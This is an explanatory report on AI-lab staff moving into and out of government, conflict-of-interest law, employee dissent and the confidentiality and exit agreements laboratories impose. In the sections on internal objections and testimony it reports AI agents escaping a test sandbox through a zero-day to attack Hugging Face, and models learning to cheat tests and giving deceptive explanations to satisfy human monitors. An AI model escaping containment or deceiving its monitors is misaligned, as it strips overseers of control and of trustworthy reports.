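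Collin Burns moved in the opposite direction, from an AI lab to government. In April 2026 he left the top job at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, less than a week after he started. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that officials demanded his resignation once the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the company was then in a dispute with the administration, so his removal may have had more to do with that dispute than with ethics rules.

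### Expertise against independence

People who defend these moves point to a shortage of expertise. Travis Moore founded TechCongress because, as a congressional staffer, he struggled to find experts on complicated technology questions, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The shortage is worse for model testing, because few people outside the laboratories have trained a frontier model. An agency that refuses to hire people from the laboratories has to rely more on what the companies tell it.

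Zwetsloot adds that former employees of AI companies are sometimes their harshest critics. Public warnings from people who have left OpenAI support this claim. He also argues that governments need their own specialists, partly to withstand corporate lobbying.

Opponents see job moves between government and the AI industry as a form of lobbying. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) calls the revolving door a tool the industry uses to pursue lax regulation and lucrative contracts. Her organisation, the Revolving Door Project, also maintains a public list of such moves, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026).

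Shares are the easiest conflict to find and fix, since an official can disclose or sell them. The hope of a later job leaves no record until the person moves, and even then nobody can prove that it affected earlier decisions. A shared outlook can affect even people who have never worked for a laboratory. Forlini reports that many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a funder, a fellow and a laboratory's safety team may all start from the same assumptions. This could make them both too friendly to the companies and too worried about extinction. A commenter in the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* passes on a claim that effective altruist funders avoided paying for public campaigns to pause AI to keep their influence with laboratories. The claim is second-hand, but an applicant could reasonably ask a funder about it.

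The better policy is probably to allow the moves, set strict rules about money and hire people who disagree with one another. A ban on laboratory experience would do too much harm. The testing centre, since renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A ban also wouldn't guarantee independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists relations between the White House and industry among the subjects that incoming Democratic committee chairs have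 promised to examine.

### US rules on shares and later jobs

The main federal rule is section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute that bars executive branch officials from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would have a direct and predictable effect on their financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child and an outside employer count as the official's own. A particular matter can be a contract, an investigation or a regulation aimed at a narrow group, such as frontier developers. A broad plan for the whole economy usually falls outside the rule.

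Under a separate ethics regulation, an official who left a company within the past year should normally stay out of matters in which that company is a party if a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality. The agency can authorise an exception.

Officials looking for their next job also face limits. Once an official starts negotiating with a company, section 208 treats the company's financial interests as the official's own. The ethics regulations apply earlier, and even sending a CV can require officials to recuse themselves from a matter and leave it to colleagues.

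Section 207 of the same title restricts what federal officials do after they leave government. Former officials may never represent a company before the federal government on a matter between specific parties, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials must also wait at least a year before they contact their old agency on someone else's behalf to seek official action. But the section does not generally stop former officials from taking a job at a company or advising it behind the scenes. The permanent ban also does not cover general rules or legislation, so an official who drafted a regulation for frontier developers could later help one of them respond to it.

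Section 208 does not apply to congressional staff, who follow House or Senate ethics rules, so it did not cover the Senate fellows in the Horizon dispute. It does cover fellows on loan to an agency, but their employer is Horizon, and the rule does not automatically extend to the investments of Horizon's donors. Think tanks and other private employers mostly set their own policies.

### An official with unlisted laboratory shares

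Suppose an engineer leaves a privately held laboratory, keeps vested shares worth $2 million, and joins CAISSI to test models. If a bad test result delayed the laboratory's next model and cut its value by 5%, he would lose $100,000, so he cannot work on that test. He may also have to stay away from tests of a close rival and from standards written for the few companies that train frontier models.

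Federal regulations exempt small holdings, such as up to $15,000 of shares in a company that is a party to the matter. But this exemption covers only publicly traded shares, so it would not help him even if he owned just $5,000 of his old employer's stock.

Selling the shares would resolve the conflict of interest, and the Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that lets an official defer capital gains tax on a required sale. But the official needs a buyer, and laboratories commonly restrict transfers of their shares. He might have to wait until the company next organises a sale for staff and former staff. Promising to give the shares to charity later would not be enough, because he would still own them until then.

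His agency could grant a waiver if it found the stake too small to be likely to affect his work. A waiver for a $2 million stake would be hard to justify unless he were very rich. Without a waiver, he has to recuse himself. A department with hundreds of staff can give the work to someone else, but in a small testing centre that deals with a handful of companies, he might have to give up much of the job it hired him to do. He should get written advice from the agency's ethics office before he resigns from the laboratory.

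### Questions for applicants and employers

An applicant should ask a prospective employer or fellowship:

- Who pays my salary, including any donor behind an intermediary fund, and do they own shares in AI companies?
- Can the donor choose fellows, see drafts or end the funding partway through?
- Which of my shares would I have to sell, by what date, and what happens if the company blocks the sale?
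- Which matters would I have to leave to colleagues, and would enough of the job remain?
- Can I publish findings that embarrass a donor or a laboratory, and who can edit or delay them?
- What could I not do for a later employer, and for how long?

An employer should ask a candidate:

- What shares, options or promised payments do you and your spouse have from AI companies?
- Are you discussing a job with any company whose products or rules you would work on?
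- What have you signed that limits what you can tell us or say in public?
- When did you last disagree openly with your funder or former employer, and what happened?

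## What laboratory staff can do from inside: objections, open letters and resignations

An employee who disagrees with a laboratory's decisions can object in an internal review, appeal to the executives or the board, sign a public letter, resign and explain why, or testify to legislators. The personal sacrifice usually increases in that order. Companies have often changed course after such protests, but they also respond to accidents, rivals and bad press, so a change that follows a protest may have another cause.

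### Objecting in internal review

An internal objection reaches decision-makers while they can still change their plans. A tester can ask colleagues to repeat an evaluation or delay a release, normally without breaking a confidentiality agreement, because those colleagues are allowed to see the evidence. She risks little unless her managers come to see her as an obstacle. But those managers often have a launch date to meet, and they can acknowledge the objection without acting on it.

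NDTV reported that one long-running security complaint at OpenAI was that most of the company's code sat in a single repository, so anyone with access could read about sensitive projects they weren't working on. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere and that the shared repository does not contain its model weights.

OpenAI has since made changes that address some of these complaints. It restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. In August 2026, according to one unnamed source, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. The timing suggests that breaches prompted this move. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI had broken into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository.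 Years of complaints had apparently led to nothing on that scale. They may have helped the engineers decide what to fix first, but nobody has shown this.

It is also unclear whether managers could have prevented the July attack by listening to staff. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed its sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test models, and the agents escaped from a test environment. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the agents used a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers did not yet know about. A routine review would probably have missed it, though it might have limited what the agents could reach afterwards.

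### Appealing to executives or the board

A board can overrule or replace the executives, so it is the natural place to take an objection when the executives are the problem. But directors get most of their information from those executives and also want the company to grow.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. Some employees who took security concerns to the leadership or the board concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's current security chief joined in October 2024, but NDTV's account does not connect his arrival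 with the memo.

Executives have a strong reason to listen to their leading researchers, who are hard to replace. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) summarises a report by the news site Axios that competition for talent had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Axios argued that these researchers now influence company policy, and pointed to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to drop a further $25 million in planned political spending. That is Axios's interpretation of his motives. Few employees have such bargaining power, and a company may simply let a junior evaluator who threatens to leave do so.

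A dispute at Google DeepMind allows a rough comparison between internal and public pressure. In September 2026, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, objected to a contract clause that banned him for life from criticising Google. He made a formal disclosure and says nothing changed. In October he quit over the company's military work. On 21 October he posted the clause on X, and the BBC published an interview about it with another former employee, Sofia Liguori. Dozens of British staff then joined an internal discussion of the clause.

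Nine days later an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. By 3 November the company had removed the post-employment ban from new hires' contracts but not from existing ones, according to International Business Times' *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Publicity very likely prompted these changes, since the formal complaint had achieved nothing for weeks. The internal protest's effect is harder to judge because it began only after the story was public.

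### Signing a collective letter

An open letter spreads the risk among its signatories, since a company can punish one critic more easily than a thousand. It also shows colleagues how many others share their worries.

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Five still worked at one of the companies, but only Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave his name. Because neither disclosure rules nor whistleblower law covered many of the risks that worried them, they asked companies to:

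- stop banning criticism about risk, or punishing it by interfering with vested equity
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed

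In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains how he and the other signatories meant these demands to work. An anonymous report should go to every director and to outside bodies at the same time, so that no single director can suppress it. For the last demand, he gives the example of a company that promises to answer within 30 days and doesn't. The employee may then talk to a reporter, but should share as little confidential information as possible. Saunders says that someone who ignores a working process and posts the company's intellectual property on Twitter would be abusing the principle.

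The last demand is probably the hardest for a company to accept. Saunders wants protection for anyone who goes public claiming that the process has failed, so the employee would in effect decide when confidentiality ends. A company might reasonably fear that some people would say this whenever they disliked the outcome.

The letter's influence is difficult to trace. OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee a week earlier, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*, and had already backed down over its exit agreements. The anonymous internal channel that SB 53 later required meets part of the second demand. The letter may have helped put that idea on the agenda, but other people's work over the following year also helped. At Google, the first demand clearly went unmet for a long time. Kirsch signed his lifetime ban in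 2024, and British staff were still protesting against the ban more than two years after the letter.

By July 2026 far more people were willing to sign. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatories soon after its launch, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warned that laboratories might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would get ahead. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI progress.

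The open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this helps to explain its wide support. People could sign if they wanted the option of slowing down later, even if they opposed using it now, and without endorsing a particular view of extinction risk.

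The signatories still disagreed about a lot. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The number of signatures therefore overstates how many people at the laboratories want slower progress.

*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea immediately, while Meta declined to comment. Staff pressure may have had little to do with the endorsements, because some of the companies' most senior people had signed and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only a week before. The endorsements were also easy to give, since they committed neither company to delaying a model.

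John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the laboratory Thinking Machines, thought the letter was valuable because it established that people across the industry knew they shared a concern. Amodei's public call in September to slow AI development fits that account, although he might have made it without the letter. The government was slower to respond, and in October Mowshowitz's *The Curve Bends You* still described it as getting in the way.

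A letter's effect is easier to judge when its target is narrow. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* recalls that Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after a staff petition. That decision covered one contract, and later managers did not feel bound by it. The company has since lifted its restrictions on military AI. In March 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but news of a classified AI deal between Google and the Pentagon emerged the following month.

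### Resigning in public

A public resignation attracts attention partly because someone who gives up a salary and shares to deliver a warning is harder to dismiss as a self-promoter. But she also loses her access to the company, so her knowledge soon goes out of date and she cannot object to the next decision from inside.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reproduces his posts on X, in which he accused both companies of “gambling with our lives” by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The main post had more than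 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

Coxon's warning was closer to open dissent than to whistleblowing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared that it would have to cut corners as the race intensified. The most newsworthy part was his claim about what colleagues admitted in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10% within a decade and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, though he did not think current models could cause extinction. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) reports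 that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also supported Coxon. Because Hubinger and Marks backed him while still working there, it was hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer.

The clearest effect of Coxon's resignation is the response from politicians, which came within days. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes the reaction as broader than after earlier warnings from laboratory staff. Democratic senators called for new rules, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the House, asked for a special session on AI.

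Other events that week had different origins. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after Coxon's announcement, too soon for Coxon to have inspired it. House members had proposed mandatory security audits in July, and Senate majority leader John Thune was already working on a bill by then. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules after trouble with its own agents.

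Two earlier resignations suggest that timing mattered. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoe Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, left early in 2026. Sharma wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions, while Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Both resignations made the news, but neither drew a comparable response from Congress. Coxon's message was more alarming, and it came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when politicians had a recent example in mind. Mowshowitz attributes the change of mood to the combination of the attack, Coxon and the events around them.

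### Testifying

A witness at a legislative hearing puts her account on the public record before lawmakers. They can ask follow-up questions and request documents, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. The witness has to appear under her own name, possibly before hostile questioners, and future employers may hold her testimony against her.

In September 2024, Saunders testified at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing called *Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives*, alongside former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and former employees of Google and Meta. He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

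Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, co-sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act eight months after the hearing, which may have contributed to his decision. Congress has still not passed the bill, and OpenAI moved a large number of engineers to security work only after the breaches of July 2026.

Hearings can be part of a wider shift in which people reveal views they had kept to themselves once they see others do the same. Mowshowitz calls this a preference cascade in *AI #189*. His examples from October 2026 include a day of testimony in New York City and the resignation of David Robinson. The idea is plausible, but many people reacting separately to the same frightening news could also produce a run of similar events.

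Staff can also reach legislators by speaking to the press anonymously. In November 2026 Axios cited more than two dozen sources on doubts within OpenAI and Anthropic about whether the companies could safely release their newest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* explains two of their worries. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat. The second is that some advanced models reportedly gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

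Readers cannot tell how many of these sources saw the tests themselves. But neither company's spokesperson disputed the account in replies quoted by International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements, adopted before the article appeared, that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price in early trading that day, but there is no evidence that the article caused the fall.

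The article led to calls for more information. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees concerned. For that to happen, at least one of them would have to give up anonymity.

### The argument over working at a laboratory

All these forms of pressure require people who care about safety to work at the laboratories, but some others who share that concern think they should not work there.

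People who favour taking such jobs argue that insiders can develop cheap safety measures for other companies to copy and try out policies that regulators might later require. Insiders also learn things that outsiders cannot, and their employer has to worry that they might leave. If the most cautious company gave up, its rivals would carry on and could hire its staff.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post, criticises 80,000 Hours for advertising laboratory jobs. Some of the jobs listed under AI safety looked to the critic more like lobbying or engineering support. The critic also argues that OpenAI's drive to build larger models led Google and others to compete, that Anthropic was going the same way, and that the job board did not warn applicants about this. A respected safety researcher may also make a company look more careful than it is. In 80,000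 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents, and the biggest AI updates*, Mowshowitz told the organisation that its advice on laboratory jobs was very wrong.

Another danger is that the job changes the person. Coxon said that many people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. They may believe this sincerely, but it also gives them a reason to keep going. Shares in the company and friendships with colleagues make the belief harder to question.

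A critic could say that Coxon himself spent three years making dangerous models more capable, but a defender could reply that far fewer people would have listened to him if he had never worked at a laboratory.

A researcher's threat to quit carries more weight if the company badly needs her, but her work then probably does more to speed up AI development. An engineer who could be replaced by someone almost as good speeds it up very little by taking the job, but also has little influence. This trade-off is a reason to be suspicious of plans to do important work on making models more capable now in order to gain influence over safety later. A safety job is easier to defend, as long as the person doing it can affect decisions and the company does not use the work mainly to release stronger models sooner.

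80,000 Hours has recently emphasized internal pressure more. Wiblin argues that staff objections, resignations and public criticism have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He says that many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that executives fear losing staff who decide they work for the bad guys.

Wiblin's main example is a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and privately circulated. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and each order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden much of state AI safety law. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state law. Wiblin urged its staff to keep objecting, because the promised changes would still not let states stop a model. The pressure apparently led to a partial concession,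 but he does not separate the effect of staff objections from that of outside criticism.

One objection to his argument is that companies may concede only what they can easily give up. Google changed a contract clause and Anthropic agreed to redraft a bill, but neither step delayed a model. OpenAI did pause some work in 2026, after its agents caused serious incidents. Internal pressure may therefore work much better on contracts, policies and public positions than on the pace of development.

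Employees who press their company to change may also resign, or the company may dismiss them, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in October 2026. Those who remain may be more loyal or more cautious. Better security could also weaken internal pressure, because fewer employees can notice a danger when a company restricts access to sensitive projects.

Automation may be the most serious problem for Wiblin's strategy. Executives listen to researchers because they need their work. If AI systems take over much of the research, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* expect, threats to resign will carry less weight just when the stakes are highest. Staff who want binding commitments from their employers should therefore press for them now, in a form outsiders can enforce.

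Another objection to staff campaigns is that a few highly paid researchers have no democratic mandate to decide how a technology should affect everyone else. This is a good reason to prefer laws, but executives have no such mandate either, so it is a weak reason for staff to keep quiet.

Someone who accepts a laboratory job should decide beforehand what would make her object, go public or leave, and tell a friend outside the company what she has decided. She should also keep enough savings to live for several months without a salary, and avoid relying on unvested shares. Otherwise she may not be able to afford to resign, and the threat of resigning is what gives her influence.

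## What employment and exit agreements forbid

When they join, laboratory staff usually sign a confidentiality and invention agreement, an arbitration agreement and the terms of any share award. When they leave, they are often offered a separation agreement, in which they give up legal claims against the company and may promise not to criticise it. The confidentiality duties they accepted on joining generally continue after the job ends, but they can resign without accepting new ones. Daniel Kokotajlo turned down the exit agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. He explained online that he was still not completely free to speak because of what he had signed on joining, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

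### Reading the main terms

The effect of a confidentiality clause depends mostly on how it defines confidential information. A narrow definition might cover model weights, source code and customer data, while a broad one covers anything non-public that an employee learns at work, including evidence of a danger. The effect also depends on whether the clause has an exception that lets an employee report to a government agency without telling the company first. An exception for disclosures "required by law" is much weaker, because it covers a subpoena but probably not a voluntary report.

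An employee should check how long a non-disparagement clause lasts, whether it exempts reports to the authorities, and whether it is mutual, meaning that the company also promises not to criticise her. Some agreements also forbid revealing that the clause exists, so colleagues can't warn one another about it and the public can't tell whether a former employee is quiet because she is satisfied or because she agreed not to criticise the company.

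Invention terms give the company ownership of what an employee creates in her job. California law exempts work she does entirely on her own time, without company equipment or secrets, unless it relates to the company's business or research. Since a laboratory's business is AI, a model-testing tool she builds at home may belong to her employer. The same agreement usually requires her to return company documents when she leaves, so she may have little evidence to support a later report.

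An arbitration clause requires employees to take disputes with the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An employee bound by one can still report a danger, but if the company fires her for it, she will have no jury, very little chance to appeal and probably a private hearing, so other employees may never learn what happened. Sayidali and colleagues note that the main federal whistleblower proposals would bar companies from imposing arbitration before a dispute arises.

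Equity terms are the hardest to check because they may be outside the employment contract, in a share plan or in the founding documents of a holding company that the contract only mentions. An employee needs to know whether the company can cancel vested shares or buy them back, and at what price. At a private laboratory, she also needs to know who may take part in a tender offer, a sale of shares that the company organises.

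Any of these clauses can deter lawful reports, even when a court would refuse to enforce the clause. LawAI makes this point about confidentiality agreements. Suppose an employee has $2 million in vested shares, and her lawyer thinks there is a 90% chance that a court would strike out the clause threatening to cancel them. Her expected loss from speaking is still $200,000 plus legal costs, with no financial gain to offset it, and many people in her position would keep quiet.

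### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit documents tied departing employees' vested equity to their silence for years before this became public. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, but AIWI traces the practice to 2017. In April 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed incorporation documents for the holding company that handled staff equity. Vox later obtained the documents and reported that former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. OpenAI could also cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who took part in tender offers.

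The exit agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. In return they kept only the equity they had already earned.

Departing OpenAI employees had little time to get advice. In two cases that Vox examined, they had seven days to sign, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for another week or two. Most signed. When one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, the company changed its threat and told him it would exclude him from future tender offers, so he would still own his shares but might have no way to sell them. OpenAI could therefore use his equity to pressure him and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

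Kokotajlo had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. He announced his departure in April 2024 but did not mention the exit agreement until 11 May, when he wrote in a forum comment that he had refused to sign it. He stood to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth and that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

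Piper (2024) made the terms public on 17 May in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, and reported that Kokotajlo had given up his equity. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper that this was a change of policy. The next day Altman apologised, saying the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it.

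Vox's second article, on 22 May, cast doubt on Altman's account. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, and Kwon had signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day condition. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, so his signature does not prove that he knew about the terms. But OpenAI did not explain how the terms had got into the documents. In 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he had known.

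OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May, telling former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore appears to have kept his shares. The company also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones unless the clause was mutual, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees.

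OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The statement did not rule out excluding former employees from a sale if they refused to sign or criticised the company.

Press coverage very probably forced the reversal. Kwon said that his team had noticed the equity provision about a month earlier, but OpenAI announced the new policy within a week of Piper's first article and contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. It is less clear how many people the company released. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, and it counts only five who have publicly confirmed their release. However, most people have no reason to announce their release, and the twelve who supported Musk's case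 openly accused OpenAI of betraying its mission, which is the kind of criticism the old agreement was meant to prevent.

### The complaint to the SEC

The Right to Warn letter followed in June, and in July the agreements came before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July referred to a formal complaint and represented “one or more anonymous and confidential” whistleblowers. The letter, which The Washington Post (2024) obtained, alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who raised concerns with federal regulators. It objected to terms that made staff seek the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and waive their right to whistleblower awards,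 and to non-disparagement clauses that did not exempt reports to the SEC.

The whistleblowers relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011. It bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule with a contract it never enforces. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped. The rule also applies to private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that paid $225,000 in 2023 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI's assurance that it had never cancelled anyone's equity therefore would not have fully answered the complaint.

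Five senators then wrote to Altman with questions in July. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), the Republican senator who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, asked OpenAI for its revised agreements. He also asked for records of all requests staff had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and for the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation.

The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint, according to AIWI. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) calls the contracts illegal, but KKC is a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Without a public decision, other laboratories cannot learn from the case which terms broke the rule.

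### Laws that limit these contracts

Rule 21F-17 covers only communications with the SEC about possible securities violations. Telling the SEC about a dangerous test result might be covered if the company had misled investors about it, but the danger alone would not be enough.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law, has included an immunity for some confidential reports since 2016. An employee may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, “solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law”. The immunity doesn't cover reports about dangers that break no law, or disclosures to journalists. It protects the employee from liability under trade secret law, but doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract. It also doesn't excuse breaking into files she has no right to open.

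Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements or in a policy the agreements refer to. A company that leaves the notice out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from an employee who was not given it. The immunity applies even if the notice is missing.

California has broader limits. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code bars employers from adopting a rule or policy that prevents staff from reporting suspected legal violations to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. Under SB 53, a frontier developer also may not use a contract to stop staff who assess or manage critical safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague.

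Since 2022, California has also restricted non-disparagement clauses that stop employees from discussing unlawful conduct at work. An employer that offers a separation agreement must tell the employee that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline could just meet that minimum, but five business days is very little time for a decision about millions of dollars.

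Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees below the level of supervisor when they act together over pay or working conditions. In a 2023 case, *McLaren Macomb*, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer broke the law just by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board's interpretation tends to change with its members. The law is also better suited to a joint complaint about overwork than to one researcher's warning about the danger a model could pose to the public.

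### Four statements by one employee

Suppose the tester in the bioweapon example works in San Francisco. When she joined, she signed a broad confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement clause, neither with any exceptions. She is considering four statements:

- a blog post that criticises the company's safety record, using only public facts
- a confidential report of the test result to California's Attorney General
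- an email to a journalist with some of the model's code
- a question to her own lawyer about whether she may report the result

| Rule | Blog post | Result to the Attorney General | Code to a journalist | Question to a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if she reveals the result |
| Non-disparagement clause | Forbidden | Possibly forbidden | Forbidden if she adds criticism | Probably allowed |
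| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No protection | No protection, since the report does not go to the SEC | No protection | No direct protection |
| Trade secret immunity | Not needed | Protected if she suspects a breach of law | No protection | Protected if she suspects a breach of law |
| California reporting laws | No protection | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of law or a catastrophic danger | No protection | No direct protection |

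The blog post reveals no secrets, but it breaks her contract. The company would struggle to enforce the clause against any part that described conduct she reasonably believed was unlawful, but it could still try to dismiss her for the rest.

Her report to the Attorney General is much better protected. If the company has published a reassuring account of the model, she may reasonably suspect it of making a false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. Both the trade secret immunity and California's reporting laws could then protect her. If the company has described the danger honestly and released the model anyway, she may have no breach of law to report, and the immunity might not apply. She could still rely on SB 53's provision on catastrophic danger, because assessing such risks is her job.

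Sending the code would be a serious mistake because she would risk dismissal, a lawsuit and possibly prosecution, even if the code proved that the model was dangerous. Describing the test result to the journalist would reveal less but would still break the confidentiality clause.

She should talk to the lawyer first. She can show him the contract and describe the problem in general terms, then share the result once he has confirmed that the immunity applies. He has to keep the conversation confidential. She should not ask the company's lawyers, because they represent the company.

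### Known terms in 2026

Laboratories rarely publish their contracts, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, company statements and published policies. OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers in 2024. Its Raising Concerns Policy, updated in January 2026, recognises that staff may report to government agencies such as the SEC, but AIWI doubts that the policy's ban on retaliation is legally binding. OpenAI still enforces its rules on confidential information and gave a breach of them as its reason for firing three safety researchers in October 2026, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

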